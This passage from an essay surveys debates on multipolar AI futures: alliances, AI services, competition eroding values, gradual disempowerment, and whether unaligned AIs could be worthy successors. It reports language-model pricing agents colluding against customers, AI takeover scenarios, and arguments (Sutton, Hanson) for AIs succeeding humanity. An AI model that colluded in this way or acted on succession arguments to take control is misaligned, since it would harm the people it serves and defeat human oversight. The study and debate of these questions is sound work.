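A shared law also has to give AIs something to lose. An AI that can't own property or enforce a contract loses little by breaking the law, so protecting people may require giving AIs some legal rights. Law doesn't entirely remove the problem of values, either. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that if builders can make AIs value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too.

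Alliances might also protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state, which can influence larger ones by joining a coalition. If two blocs of AIs each hold 49 percent of the power and people hold 2 percent, people's support gives either bloc a majority it can't get alone. If the blocs hold 60 and 38 percent instead, people's support doesn't change which bloc has the majority. Small states usually also have something to offer, such as a harbour or a vote at the United Nations. People would likewise need to keep control of something that AIs want, and be able to change sides.

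Shared values would make such alliances easier. Millidge suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, even if different developers aim at somewhat different values. As long as those values overlap in ways that are good for people, the AIs would have reason to ally against one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

Alliances can also lead to wars, and Christiano's worry about conflict between AIs applies even if many of them are on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of lasting conflict would reverse their preference for a multipolar world.

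### Services instead of agents

People need all these protections because the AIs have goals of their own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether AIs must have such goals. He observes that researchers usually imagine superintelligence as a mind pursuing goals, whereas developers build systems to perform tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service, in Drexler's sense, as a system that produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service, for example, translates a document and stops. One service could design a computer chip, another could check the design for faults, and others could do AI research. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler describes general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have as a whole. Such a system could do superhuman work without any part of it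 having the goal of running the world.

Computer security offers a small example of how limits on each part of a system can protect the whole. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, the core of an operating system, in which each component can use only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, so an intruder who breaks into one component doesn't gain control of the others. Its designers have proved mathematically that this isolation holds. Autonomous systems that used seL4 also withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

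AI has only partly developed in this direction. Companies now train one large model and use it for thousands of tasks, so services that look separate may all have the same flaws. Owners also have reasons to want AIs with open-ended goals. Someone who wants to get rich would rather tell an AI to make as much money as it can than order a hundred separate tasks and figure out how to combine them.

AI systems that stick to their tasks can still do harm together. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand seems high. The restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner,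 although each AI has done exactly what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that an AI trained to treat the world as fixed, as developers now train it, is unlikely to be cooperative, even if it can solve almost any task. A model learns from a fixed body of text and then from a fixed measure of reward, and developers judge it by fixed tests. None of these reacts to what the model does. In the usual mathematical description, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the AI takes action a in state s, and training treats P as the same whatever strategy the AI follows. After release, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to the AI's strategy, π, so the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). The harder the AI exploits a pattern in old data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

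Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very clever AI could predict how everyone will react, because no past data can describe a world that contains an AI nobody has released before. People may also act differently because they know an AI is predicting them. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't make the AI's decisions legitimate, because open societies expect the people affected to have a chance to object.

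Trivedi and colleagues also answer the claim that competition will produce cooperation without anyone designing for it. They accept that this can happen when partners meet repeatedly and can identify one another, and when cheats suffer for cheating before the damage builds up. But dealings with AIs are often anonymous, and an owner can retrain a system with a bad reputation or release it again through a shell company. They cite an experiment in which competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate, but the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identifiable partners and fixed rules, so the conditions for cooperation were already there.

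Other studies that Trivedi and colleagues cite found that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, although no one had told them to collude. The agents learned to cooperate with one another at their customers' expense.

None of this makes a single AI the safer option. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if a lone system's goals were slightly wrong, it would have no rivals to limit the damage, and it would still have to deal with people and institutions that react to it. Their argument is also about current methods, which developers could change. They want developers to test each AI among counterparts that adapt to its behaviour, and to score the whole group's results as well as the AI's performance on its own task.

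## The view that competition would wear good values away

Even if developers solve alignment completely, so that every AI does exactly what its owner wants, competition could still produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" is about this possibility. Competition favours power, which is not the same as goodness. If an agent can gain some power by giving up leisure, beauty or concern for the weak, agents that do so will tend to overtake agents that don't. For example, a firm in a highly competitive business may give its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive. Carlsmith worries that competition could even eliminate consciousness if unconscious workers turned out to be cheaper.

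He is talking about the very long run, and he assumes that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who are trying to make it good. Millidge, by contrast, expects competition to produce cooperative values without anyone aiming at them.

The best-known early version of this worry is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander describes "multipolar traps", in which one competitor discovers how to get ahead by sacrificing something that all of them value. The others must then make the same sacrifice or lose to it. Once they have all done so, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone. *Moloch*, a later commentary, quotes his example of coffee plantations that discover a pesticide that increases the crop but makes customers sick. The customers don't know, and the government hasn't yet regulated it. Even a grower who cares about his customers may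 go out of business if he refuses to use the pesticide, because he will have less coffee to sell.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish. That may be true in a village where people know which grower to avoid. But competition will tend to remove even that 5 percent of unselfishness if it makes a grower's coffee more expensive.

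### Who does the work and who decides what it is for

Carlsmith doesn't think people can compete as workers in the long run, because he expects machines to do nearly every job better and more cheaply than biological humans. Some people reply that everyone will still want a human priest or poet, but the customers would need money to pay for one. Carlsmith thinks that keeping human labour important forever would take massive limits on competition, and he doesn't favour that path.

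Human values could still compete, because whoever does the work can be directed by someone else's values. Parents who can't fight can hire a guard to protect their sleeping children. The guard does the work, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children don't have to do anything. Similarly, everyone might have an AI that earns money and fends off threats, then hands over the proceeds for them to spend as they like. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that values separate so neatly from the skill used to pursue them, but he uses it to ask what could still go wrong if it worked.

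Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the disadvantage a developer takes on in making an AI pursue the intended goal, such as six months of safety tests while a rival is already selling its product. Better techniques might eliminate that disadvantage, but the goal itself may create another. An AI that its developers have successfully taught never to lie can't win a contract by lying, and no progress in alignment research will change that. Carlsmith thinks this second disadvantage best explains why people still find the future frightening when they imagine that someone has solved alignment.

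### When institutions no longer need people

The parents can direct the guard only while they can pay him, or while a court will make him keep his contract. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this kind of control without any AI rebelling. They say economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they couldn't run without people. People have some deliberate influence through voting and shopping, but these systems' need for human work may matter more. That need is also easier to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.

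In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AIs do the work, the money goes elsewhere unless someone redistributes it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will also be slower than one that doesn't, so competition may prevent managers from keeping people in charge even if they would like to. People may stop training for a job years before an AI can do it, which makes the AI more necessary when it comes.

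Governments also need people to pay taxes, carry out policy, and serve as soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend on its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law means.

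Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined everyone who believed it eventually had no believers left. That limit disappears if AIs can keep an idea going by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

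Even a healthy government might not be able to correct a bad economy. Suppose it taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but people now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes, so the economic problem has become a political one. Kulveit and colleagues call this comfortable loss of influence relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy. All of this could happen even if each AI followed its instructions correctly.

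Owning the AIs might not be enough protection either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

The oil states are weaker evidence than they might seem. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and still depends on its workers. Institutions can apparently keep old habits for decades after the original reason for them weakens, but nobody knows whether they could do so for centuries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A crisis or a deliberate pause might give people time to respond while institutions still need them.

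### Losses that an agreement could prevent

Carlsmith thinks writers on this subject often confuse two problems, and he considers one of them much easier to solve. One of the two is negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than they would be under some available alternative. Suppose two AIs have 100 units of resources each and spend 30 of them on weapons aimed at each other. If both cut their spending to 5, the balance between them stays the same and each has 25 more units for other uses. A race to colonise space could be wasteful in the same way if each side burned huge amounts of fuel to arrive slightly before the other.

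The remedy is an agreement to slow the race, which every party would prefer. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such losses can be avoided, since better technology may make it easier to keep promises and to check that others keep theirs. He admits that coordinating is easier to recommend than to do. AIs that became good at making such agreements could also leave people out of them, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

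But an agreement works only if all the parties dislike the race, because an agent that wants to race for its own sake gains nothing by agreeing.

### When good values can't copy the winner

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) defines the assumption as the claim that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, as with money or computing power. The name comes from a mathematical argument about some games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. In these games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy.

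Carlsmith imagines a contest between a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both first need energy, factories and protection from attack, and they can get these in the same ways. They differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips, so the utilitarian has no reason to fall behind before then.

Wei Dai, who writes about alignment, objected in the comments that people often make mistakes about what would serve their own goals. An AI that defers to them will make the same mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they wouldn't need to understand it. An owner could ask an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and let the AI work out how. He added that people might still hand their resources to an unaligned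 AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The assumption is about what people could do, so it would be little comfort if most of them did something else.

Carlsmith's main example of a failure is a set of values he calls "locust-like". Locusts want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and they have no other use for the resources. The paperclip maker wants to turn each new galaxy it reaches into paperclips, while the locusts might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. The utilitarian could copy them only by burning the galaxy too, and then it would have nowhere to put the happy minds.

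It can't bargain with the locusts either. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker would both be glad to slow down and waste less, but the locusts would see a slower race as a loss. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard.

In questions after his talk, Carlsmith began to regret the word "locust", because it suggests a pest, and proposed "power maximiser" instead. A listener pointed out that the first such agents would probably be only partly power maximisers. Carlsmith agreed, but thought competition would keep pushing them further in that direction. For example, an executive may start out wanting a larger company so that she can fund hospitals, and gradually come to want a larger company for its own sake. If executives who forget about the hospitals do better, they will become more common.

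Good values might also be at a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. An agent whose moral constraints rule out lying and stealing may face a rival that does both. The most effective strategy might require tyranny or great suffering, in which case a good agent could use it to win only by destroying part of what it was trying to protect. Liberal democracies have done well over the past hundred years, which is some evidence that decency and power go together. But Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much from one century about all possible political systems, including those that no longer need human workers.

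An AI that cares about biological humans has to keep them alive, which requires breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. An enemy can also threaten those humans to make the AI surrender. A rival that had only machines to protect could put them underground or in deep space and ignore such threats.

Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values, so they don't have to spend time and effort checking. Values may also differ in how easily they spread by persuasion. If talking someone into a grudge takes an hour and talking them out of it takes a year, grudges have an advantage whether or not they're justified. And an agent that stops to think about what it really wants may lose to one that doesn't, especially in a race to launch the first ships. The hasty agent would claim the territory first, even if it might regret its choice on reflection.

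Some possible set of values would probably have an advantage over ours. Carlsmith acknowledged that he could pick whichever rival made the problem look worst, and that many bad agents would have handicaps too. A dictator, for example, might also have a fragile population to protect. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. The danger therefore depends on whether real competition would produce rivals whose values give them an advantage, and nobody has shown how likely that is.

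One listener thought markets were a better model, since firms compete by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money. If unconscious AIs that want staples and paperclips own everything, they will build excellent factories and trade with one another for what they want, and no conscious being will benefit. Markets might reward good values as long as people with good values are rich, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that they would stay rich.

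### One percent a round

A small disadvantage can become a large one if it compounds. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and expand in rounds. One puts everything into growth and multiplies its resources by g each round. The other spends a little on music, care for the old or whatever else it values, and multiplies its resources by 0.99g. After n rounds, g cancels out and the second group's share of the total is

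0.99^n / (1 + 0.99^n).

| Rounds | Share of the group that spends 1% on what it values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If g is 2, the second group still almost doubles its resources every round. With unlimited room and a peaceful neighbour, it might not care about its share, but the share matters if resources run out or if the larger group can attack.

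If resources run out, the slower group's loss depends on how many rounds that takes. Suppose each group starts with one unit, and the reachable universe contains a trillion. If the faster group doubles every round, the two groups have claimed everything after about 40 rounds, and the slower group has about 40 percent. If the faster group grows by only 10 percent a round, claiming everything takes about 290 rounds, and the slower group ends up with about 5 percent. A 1 percent sacrifice reduces the slower group's share far more when growth is slow, because there are more rounds in which to fall behind.

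A speed limit changes the result. Nothing travels faster than light, so once ships are close to that speed, burning more fuel adds almost no speed. Suppose the two groups expand in opposite directions at the same top speed, but the second leaves 10 years late because it stopped to think. The volume of space a group can reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. A century after the first departure, the second group has covered 90 percent of its rival's distance, so it has 0.9³, or 73 percent, as much territory, which is 42 percent of the total. After 1,000 years its share is 49.2 percent, and after 10,000 years it is 49.9 percent. The delay matters less and less because it stays at 10 years while the distances grow.

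Even if the second group always travels 1 percent slower, it holds 97 percent (0.99³) as much territory as its rival, so its share stays at 49.2 percent forever. The loss no longer compounds, because more wealth can't make the frontier move faster.

Territory that is easy to defend has a similar effect. Suppose the groups have divided a region in half, and either can hold off any attack with 2 percent of what it owns. The second group can then spend the other 98 percent on music without losing its half to the locusts.

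Nobody knows whether territory in space would be that easy to defend. People often tell Carlsmith they are confident it would be, and their confidence surprises him. One commenter on the talk put the chance at about 80 percent, because an attacker has to send its forces across enormous distances while the defender is already there, but added that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack. Some theories in physics also allow for vacuum decay, in which a change in empty space would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If an agent could trigger it deliberately, holding territory would not protect against it.

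### What it would take to limit competition

If physics doesn't stop competition from wearing good values away, someone would have to. Carlsmith considers banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, and enforcing limits on reproduction, weapons, new technology or the colonisation of space. Limits that only some agents obey would help the others win, so the enforcer would have to be stronger than anyone who wanted to break them and able to anticipate problems. Competition also happens inside governments and companies, and even among the habits within a single mind, so it isn't clear where enforcement could stop.

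Carlsmith finds the idea of a strong central power frightening. He compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. People who call for such a power usually imagine it run well, but they may get an incompetent or totalitarian one instead. It could also act like a guild, keeping out newcomers to protect its members and preventing growth and discovery for a very long time. If its values went wrong, no rival would be left to correct them. Bostrom had the same worry about a singleton.

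A listener proposed allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. That would leave most agents free, and Carlsmith agreed that it would help if locusts turned out to be the only serious problem. But someone would still have to identify the locusts. An agent that wants only to grow has a reason to claim that it loves music, so even a narrow ban could require the power to inspect every mind.

A society's limits on competition at home also don't restrain its rivals elsewhere. Alexander thought that an authoritarian society might escape the traps for a while but probably could not compete with unconstrained foreign civilisations. He put his hope in a "Gardener", an entity that would optimise for human values and defeat the competitive forces. Carlsmith accepts that a restrained civilisation would lose to fully grown power maximisers from another star, but he guesses that none are within reach,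 because life may be extremely rare.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss milder limits, such as human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AIs may own, and higher taxes on the revenue they generate. These limits have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The more a rule costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and if only some countries adopt the rule, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They would also like people to have AI delegates that can argue for them at the speed of other AIs, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

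Whether these dangers are worth accepting depends partly on how bad unlimited competition would be. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be better than it sounds. Locusts would have to be superintelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, and perhaps any mind that can model itself is conscious. He is less hopeful about kindness, since even agents that need allies don't need to be nice to the weak. Despite the dangers, he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

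### Could values escape competition altogether?

People might not need permanent limits if AIs could make their own goals unchangeable. An AI could then save resources for ten thousand years, doing whatever its most ruthless competitor did, and afterwards use everything it had saved for what its owners wanted. Competition would still determine the AI's strategies, but it would no longer change its goals.

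This plan needs the goals to survive every change of design, and it is an open question whether they could. Even if they can, ensuring this may slow an AI's growth. Suppose a careful AI gives up 1 percent of its growth in each generation to check that its successor has the right goals, while a rival accepts any powerful successor. The arithmetic is the same as for the two expanding groups, so the careful lineage has 27 percent of the resources after 100 generations. It may also hesitate to try a radical new design, or to send copies far away where it can't watch them. Some countries founded colonies that later broke away but spread the parent country's language and customs further than a more cautious country could have.

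A lineage that puts no effort into passing on its values is also at a disadvantage, because its descendants may soon be nothing like it, and they might even be cautious. Competition could therefore favour an intermediate amount of care. That would be a problem for anyone relying on an AI to serve human values unchanged after ten thousand years of ruthless growth, but it would also handicap an AI committed to making paperclips forever. A single ruler could suppress its outside rivals, though its own departments and copies might still compete for influence within it.

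Even if competition never ended, different starting points could lead to different outcomes. Agents mostly have to adapt to other agents, so many different arrangements could be stable once enough agents had adopted them. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years, yet they still carry traits from their earliest ancestors. Some of the first AIs' values might likewise last in their successors, although nobody could say in advance which ones.

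## The view that AIs with other values may be worthy heirs

Some writers think people should welcome AIs with other values as heirs, much as they would grandchildren, rather than fight them as invaders. Every generation eventually loses control of the future, and grandchildren may abandon their grandparents' religion, language and taste in music without making the world any worse.

### Children of the mind

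The roboticist Hans Moravec made this view famous with his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots as intelligent as people to be common within fifty years. Machines would then design better machines, and culture could continue without human bodies. Moravec saw these machines as humanity's offspring and was content for them to take over. He thought people might even join them, and imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain layer by layer with a program that does the same work, while the patient stays awake and reports any difference.

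Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AIs by reward), has defended AI succession in talks and interviews since 2023. He argues that nobody can get all of humanity to agree on one course, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. Since the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power, he concludes that AIs will sooner or later succeed people. He thinks people should prepare for this and take pride in it. But the argument shows at most that some AI will take over, and people may still be able to influence which one.

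Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that people fear AIs as they would fear an alien invasion, although AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever passes behaviour from one generation to the next. For billions of years that was mostly DNA, but in people it has been mostly culture for at least the past ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, art, law and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection favours parents who help their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson thinks fighting AIs because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

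Hanson compares this to banning people from leaving Earth because those in space would one day outnumber those at home and might attack them. He thinks such a ban makes no sense while nobody lives in space, because the future settlers would be our descendants too.

But what natural selection favours is a poor guide to what people should want, as sperm donation shows. The settlers are also an easy case, because everyone expects them to love their children and enjoy a joke. Nobody knows whether AIs will do anything similar.

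Hanson also argues that our human descendants, like AIs, will differ from us. His blog post *AI fear is mostly fear of future* assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed over the past 100,000 years roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, someone who lived to eighty would see as much change as 4,000 years would bring now. Even if nobody built an AI, old people would share the world with younger people who had very different values and more power.

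Hanson then asks what would make AI descendants worse. He doubts it matters much that they would come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. He accepts that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans, though he finds such a sudden takeover implausible. A commenter replied that he had barely mentioned the main difference, that everyone dies in the AI story. In the post, Hanson asks readers how sure they are that fast-changing human descendants would be far less likely to kill their elders.

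*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023) attributes the fear partly to prejudice against artificial minds. Hanson also thinks people fear change, especially when they don't know what future AIs will be like.

### What do children inherit?

Parenting may matter more than Hanson thinks. Without being taught, a newborn girl feels pain and hunger and wants company, and later she will feel shame, pride and pity. Upbringing builds on these feelings. A father who asks, "How would you like it if he took your toy?" is relying on his daughter's dislike of losing toys and her ability to feel sorry for another child. She also grows up among children of roughly her own strength, who stop playing with her if she cheats.

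An AI gets a different part of this inheritance. A language model is trained on far more text than any child could read, including many descriptions of pity. But it could learn to give considerate answers without wanting what a considerate person wants, just as a selfish actor can play a generous man.

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares (2022) thinks evolution is much more likely than training to produce something like kindness, and lists several differences between the two. One is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it can pass on only general drives and ways of learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts an AI's connections directly. Another is that evolution favoured ancestors who left descendants over many generations, often in societies where they had to get along with one another,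 while developers reward AIs for success at tasks that seem to require intelligence.

He doesn't think developers could solve this by putting AIs in a pen and rewarding the ones that multiply. The AIs' design would still be very different from a brain's, and the pen would differ from our ancestors' world in ways its builders hadn't noticed.

Unlike parents, developers can test an AI in a million situations before releasing it, and return to an earlier version if it turns out badly. But parents need less control, because one bad child among billions of people can usually do only limited harm. She can't copy herself or outthink everyone who might stop her.

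### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

In 2018 Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He noticed that many people feel they should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, when one could just as well compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies maximising something like profit, and it isn't obvious that anyone should be happy for it.

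Pessimism about unaligned AIs can also come from a poor comparison. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, people who expect such AIs to create almost nothing of value often picture a stereotype, usually the paperclip maximiser. They assume that AIs will have alien or random preferences unless developers make extraordinary efforts to prevent it.

Christiano warned against confusing sympathy for an AI with approval of its plans. Most people would want a doctor to treat a murderer who was in pain, but they wouldn't want the murderer to run the country. Similarly, an AI may deserve kind treatment even if it would do nothing good with the universe. This confusion could become dangerous if developers build AIs that are very good at seeming lovable, because anyone who opposed putting them in charge would look heartless.

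Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the gamble is worth 90 percent as much as a future with an aligned AI, so a good successor must achieve at least that much. Christiano guessed that the value of what unaligned AIs do on their own terms might make up for 25 percent of what people lose by failing at alignment, though he said further thought could move this figure to zero or above 90 percent. If 25 percent is about right, the average unaligned AI is far from being a good successor.

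He still thought some would be worthy heirs, because of the golden rule. Suppose beings much like us evolved elsewhere and had to choose between handing their world to us and taking a serious risk of ruining it. We would want them to hand it over, so perhaps we should do the same for them.

Christiano described a version of this that he admitted was far-fetched. People could simulate a planet until a civilisation evolved there, then give it control of the real world only if tests showed that its members would hand over their own world in the same situation. If every decent civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to risk extinction by trying to build an aligned AI. The argument is strongest for minds that arose in much the same way as ours, so it offers less support for handing the world to a trained language model.

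Christiano considered all this a backup plan, because people with an aligned AI could still decide later to let minds less like ours inherit the universe, but they couldn't take it back from an unaligned AI.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that humanity may also have to consider minds that already exist elsewhere. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whichever beings' preferences or agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, gods, or the programmers of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because one could exist in several ways. An infinite universe, for example, would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none of them could ever reach Earth.

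The host may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom thinks people would have practical reasons to respect those norms. An AI from Earth might one day meet members of the host, or the members might predict how newcomers will behave and treat them accordingly.

We may have moral reasons too. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open, you have some reason to leave it open, even if you're strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths, far more capable minds are more likely than we are to have discovered them. Bostrom therefore wants people to build AIs that will be good cosmic citizens, much as parents raise children to respect people outside the family. Such an AI would cooperate with others and wouldn't insist on human values at any cost.

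Nobody knows what these norms are, or whether there are any. Bostrom accepts that members of the host might even be in conflict with one another. People could leave most decisions to a wiser later civilisation, but he points out that this works only if that civilisation is willing to follow the norms.

His argument also doesn't favour unaligned AIs in general. The host might reasonably object to an AI that turned every star it reached into paperclips. A good cosmic citizen needs particular values, such as humility and a willingness to cooperate, and training could fail to produce these, as it could fail to produce care for people.

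### Strange minds and dull ones

Soares welcomes much of what the defenders of succession hope for. He wants people to build and befriend silicon minds with new kinds of desires. He would like our children to have values that astonish him, and expects the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien. He and Yudkowsky say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the supplement to their book, that they care about the welfare of all minds, including those that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They also want humanity to build superintelligence someday.

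But Soares expects an AI built with anything like present methods to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. In his view, the best future would come from an aligned superintelligence. People who never built one would do much worse, a random alien species that had solved its own alignment problem would probably do worse still, and a misaligned AI would do worst. He ranks the aliens above the AI because evolution would have shaped them too, so they would be more likely to care about some of the things people care about.

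Soares quotes a scenario in which a research AI's goal begins as something like a reward counter on a chip. The goal changes as the system modifies itself, until a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip satisfies it best. He uses the story to illustrate how different the development of an AI is from the evolution of an animal, and doesn't expect events to follow it exactly.

Soares answers the objection that preferring people to molecules is just human prejudice by saying that tolerance is itself a human value, and that it doesn't require indifference. He imagines ant-people who would like to kill us and lay eggs in our corpses. He would still be friendly to them and trade with them, but he would step in if they were about to wipe out a weaker species called the Fuzzies, even if nobody thanked him. He doesn't believe in a standard of value outside all minds, so he thinks people have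 to judge the future by their own values, including their wish to become better. Bostrom is more open to the possibility that wiser minds know moral truths we have missed.

This is a good answer to the charge of prejudice, but it doesn't show that AIs will want something as empty as molecules. The faults of actual models have recognisable causes, so a future AI's goals may be less random than in the scenario, though they could still be bad. For example, an AI that had learned to want approval might fill the galaxies with tiny machines that approve of everything it does.

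### Would anyone be there?

A future full of intelligent AIs might contain no conscious beings. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. If AIs aren't conscious, many people would consider even a brilliant civilisation of them empty.

Soares thinks human consciousness was an accident of our evolution and that intelligence doesn't require it. To show how the two can be separate, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the chosen outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the machine will produce one despite every obstacle, without thinking or feeling anything. He also suspects that human consciousness depends on at least one flawed mental shortcut, which AIs would be very unlikely to share. He gave about a 90 percent chance that, out of hundreds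 of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious.

The time machine shows that something could steer the world without being conscious, but it does this by repeatedly restarting the universe, without any reasoning. A real AI can't do that, so it has to remember, plan and notice its own mistakes, and consciousness might come with some of those abilities.

Matthew Barnett takes nearly the opposite view in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He considers unaligned AIs comparable to people in moral value. He argues that, on various physicalist views, we should expect AIs to be conscious even if they don't share human preferences. Physicalism is the view that consciousness is a physical process and doesn't need a soul. If that is right, silicon might support consciousness as well as brain tissue does. If each new layer in Moravec's patient does exactly the same work as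 the one it replaces, she will keep saying that she feels fine. It would be odd if her experience faded while everything she thought and said about it stayed the same.

But physicalism alone doesn't determine which physical processes are conscious, so Soares could accept it and still think that very few are. And Moravec's patient ends up with a copy of a human brain, whereas a trained AI has a different design.

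Evolution also leaves it unclear whether AIs would be conscious. Pain steers animals away from injury, and if it is the simplest way to do that, training might produce something like it. But humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, so we can't tell whether consciousness was necessary for our intelligence or accidental. Asking an AI won't help much, because a model trained on millions of descriptions of human experience can write another one whether or not it feels anything.

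Even a conscious AI might not be a worthy heir, because it could be miserable or want the wrong things. Christiano thought an AI's preferences mattered much more than its experiences. A single joyful AI might cover every planet with unfeeling factories, while an unconscious one might fill the galaxies with happy creatures.

Soares thinks people might, on reflection, prefer a universe of unconscious aliens with a rich and strange culture to an empty one. His low opinion of AI futures therefore depends at least as much on his expectation that AIs would do something boring with the universe as on whether they would be conscious.

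### How much control should people want?

In his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", Carlsmith takes a position between Hanson and Soares. He agrees that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for enemies, but he thinks some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes murder, for example, you can reasonably try to keep him from gaining power.

Carlsmith isn't convinced by Hanson's claim that AIs will be much like us. An AI can fit into a human job without having human values. Laws that protect people may also stop working once AIs hold most of the power.

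He finds it more interesting that human values might change beyond recognition even without AI. But this could be a reason for more control over the future. If our human descendants would eventually care only about paperclips, anyone who wants a good future would have a reason to influence human values as well as those of AIs.

Hanson notes that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make our values more like theirs. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If people accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered with their values.

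Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad once they had understood our values and thought about them. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson doubts that reason had much to do with such changes in values. But if the Greeks would still be horrified by us after careful thought, it is hard to see why we should let our own future go the same way. Carlsmith suspects they would be less horrified than Hanson supposes.

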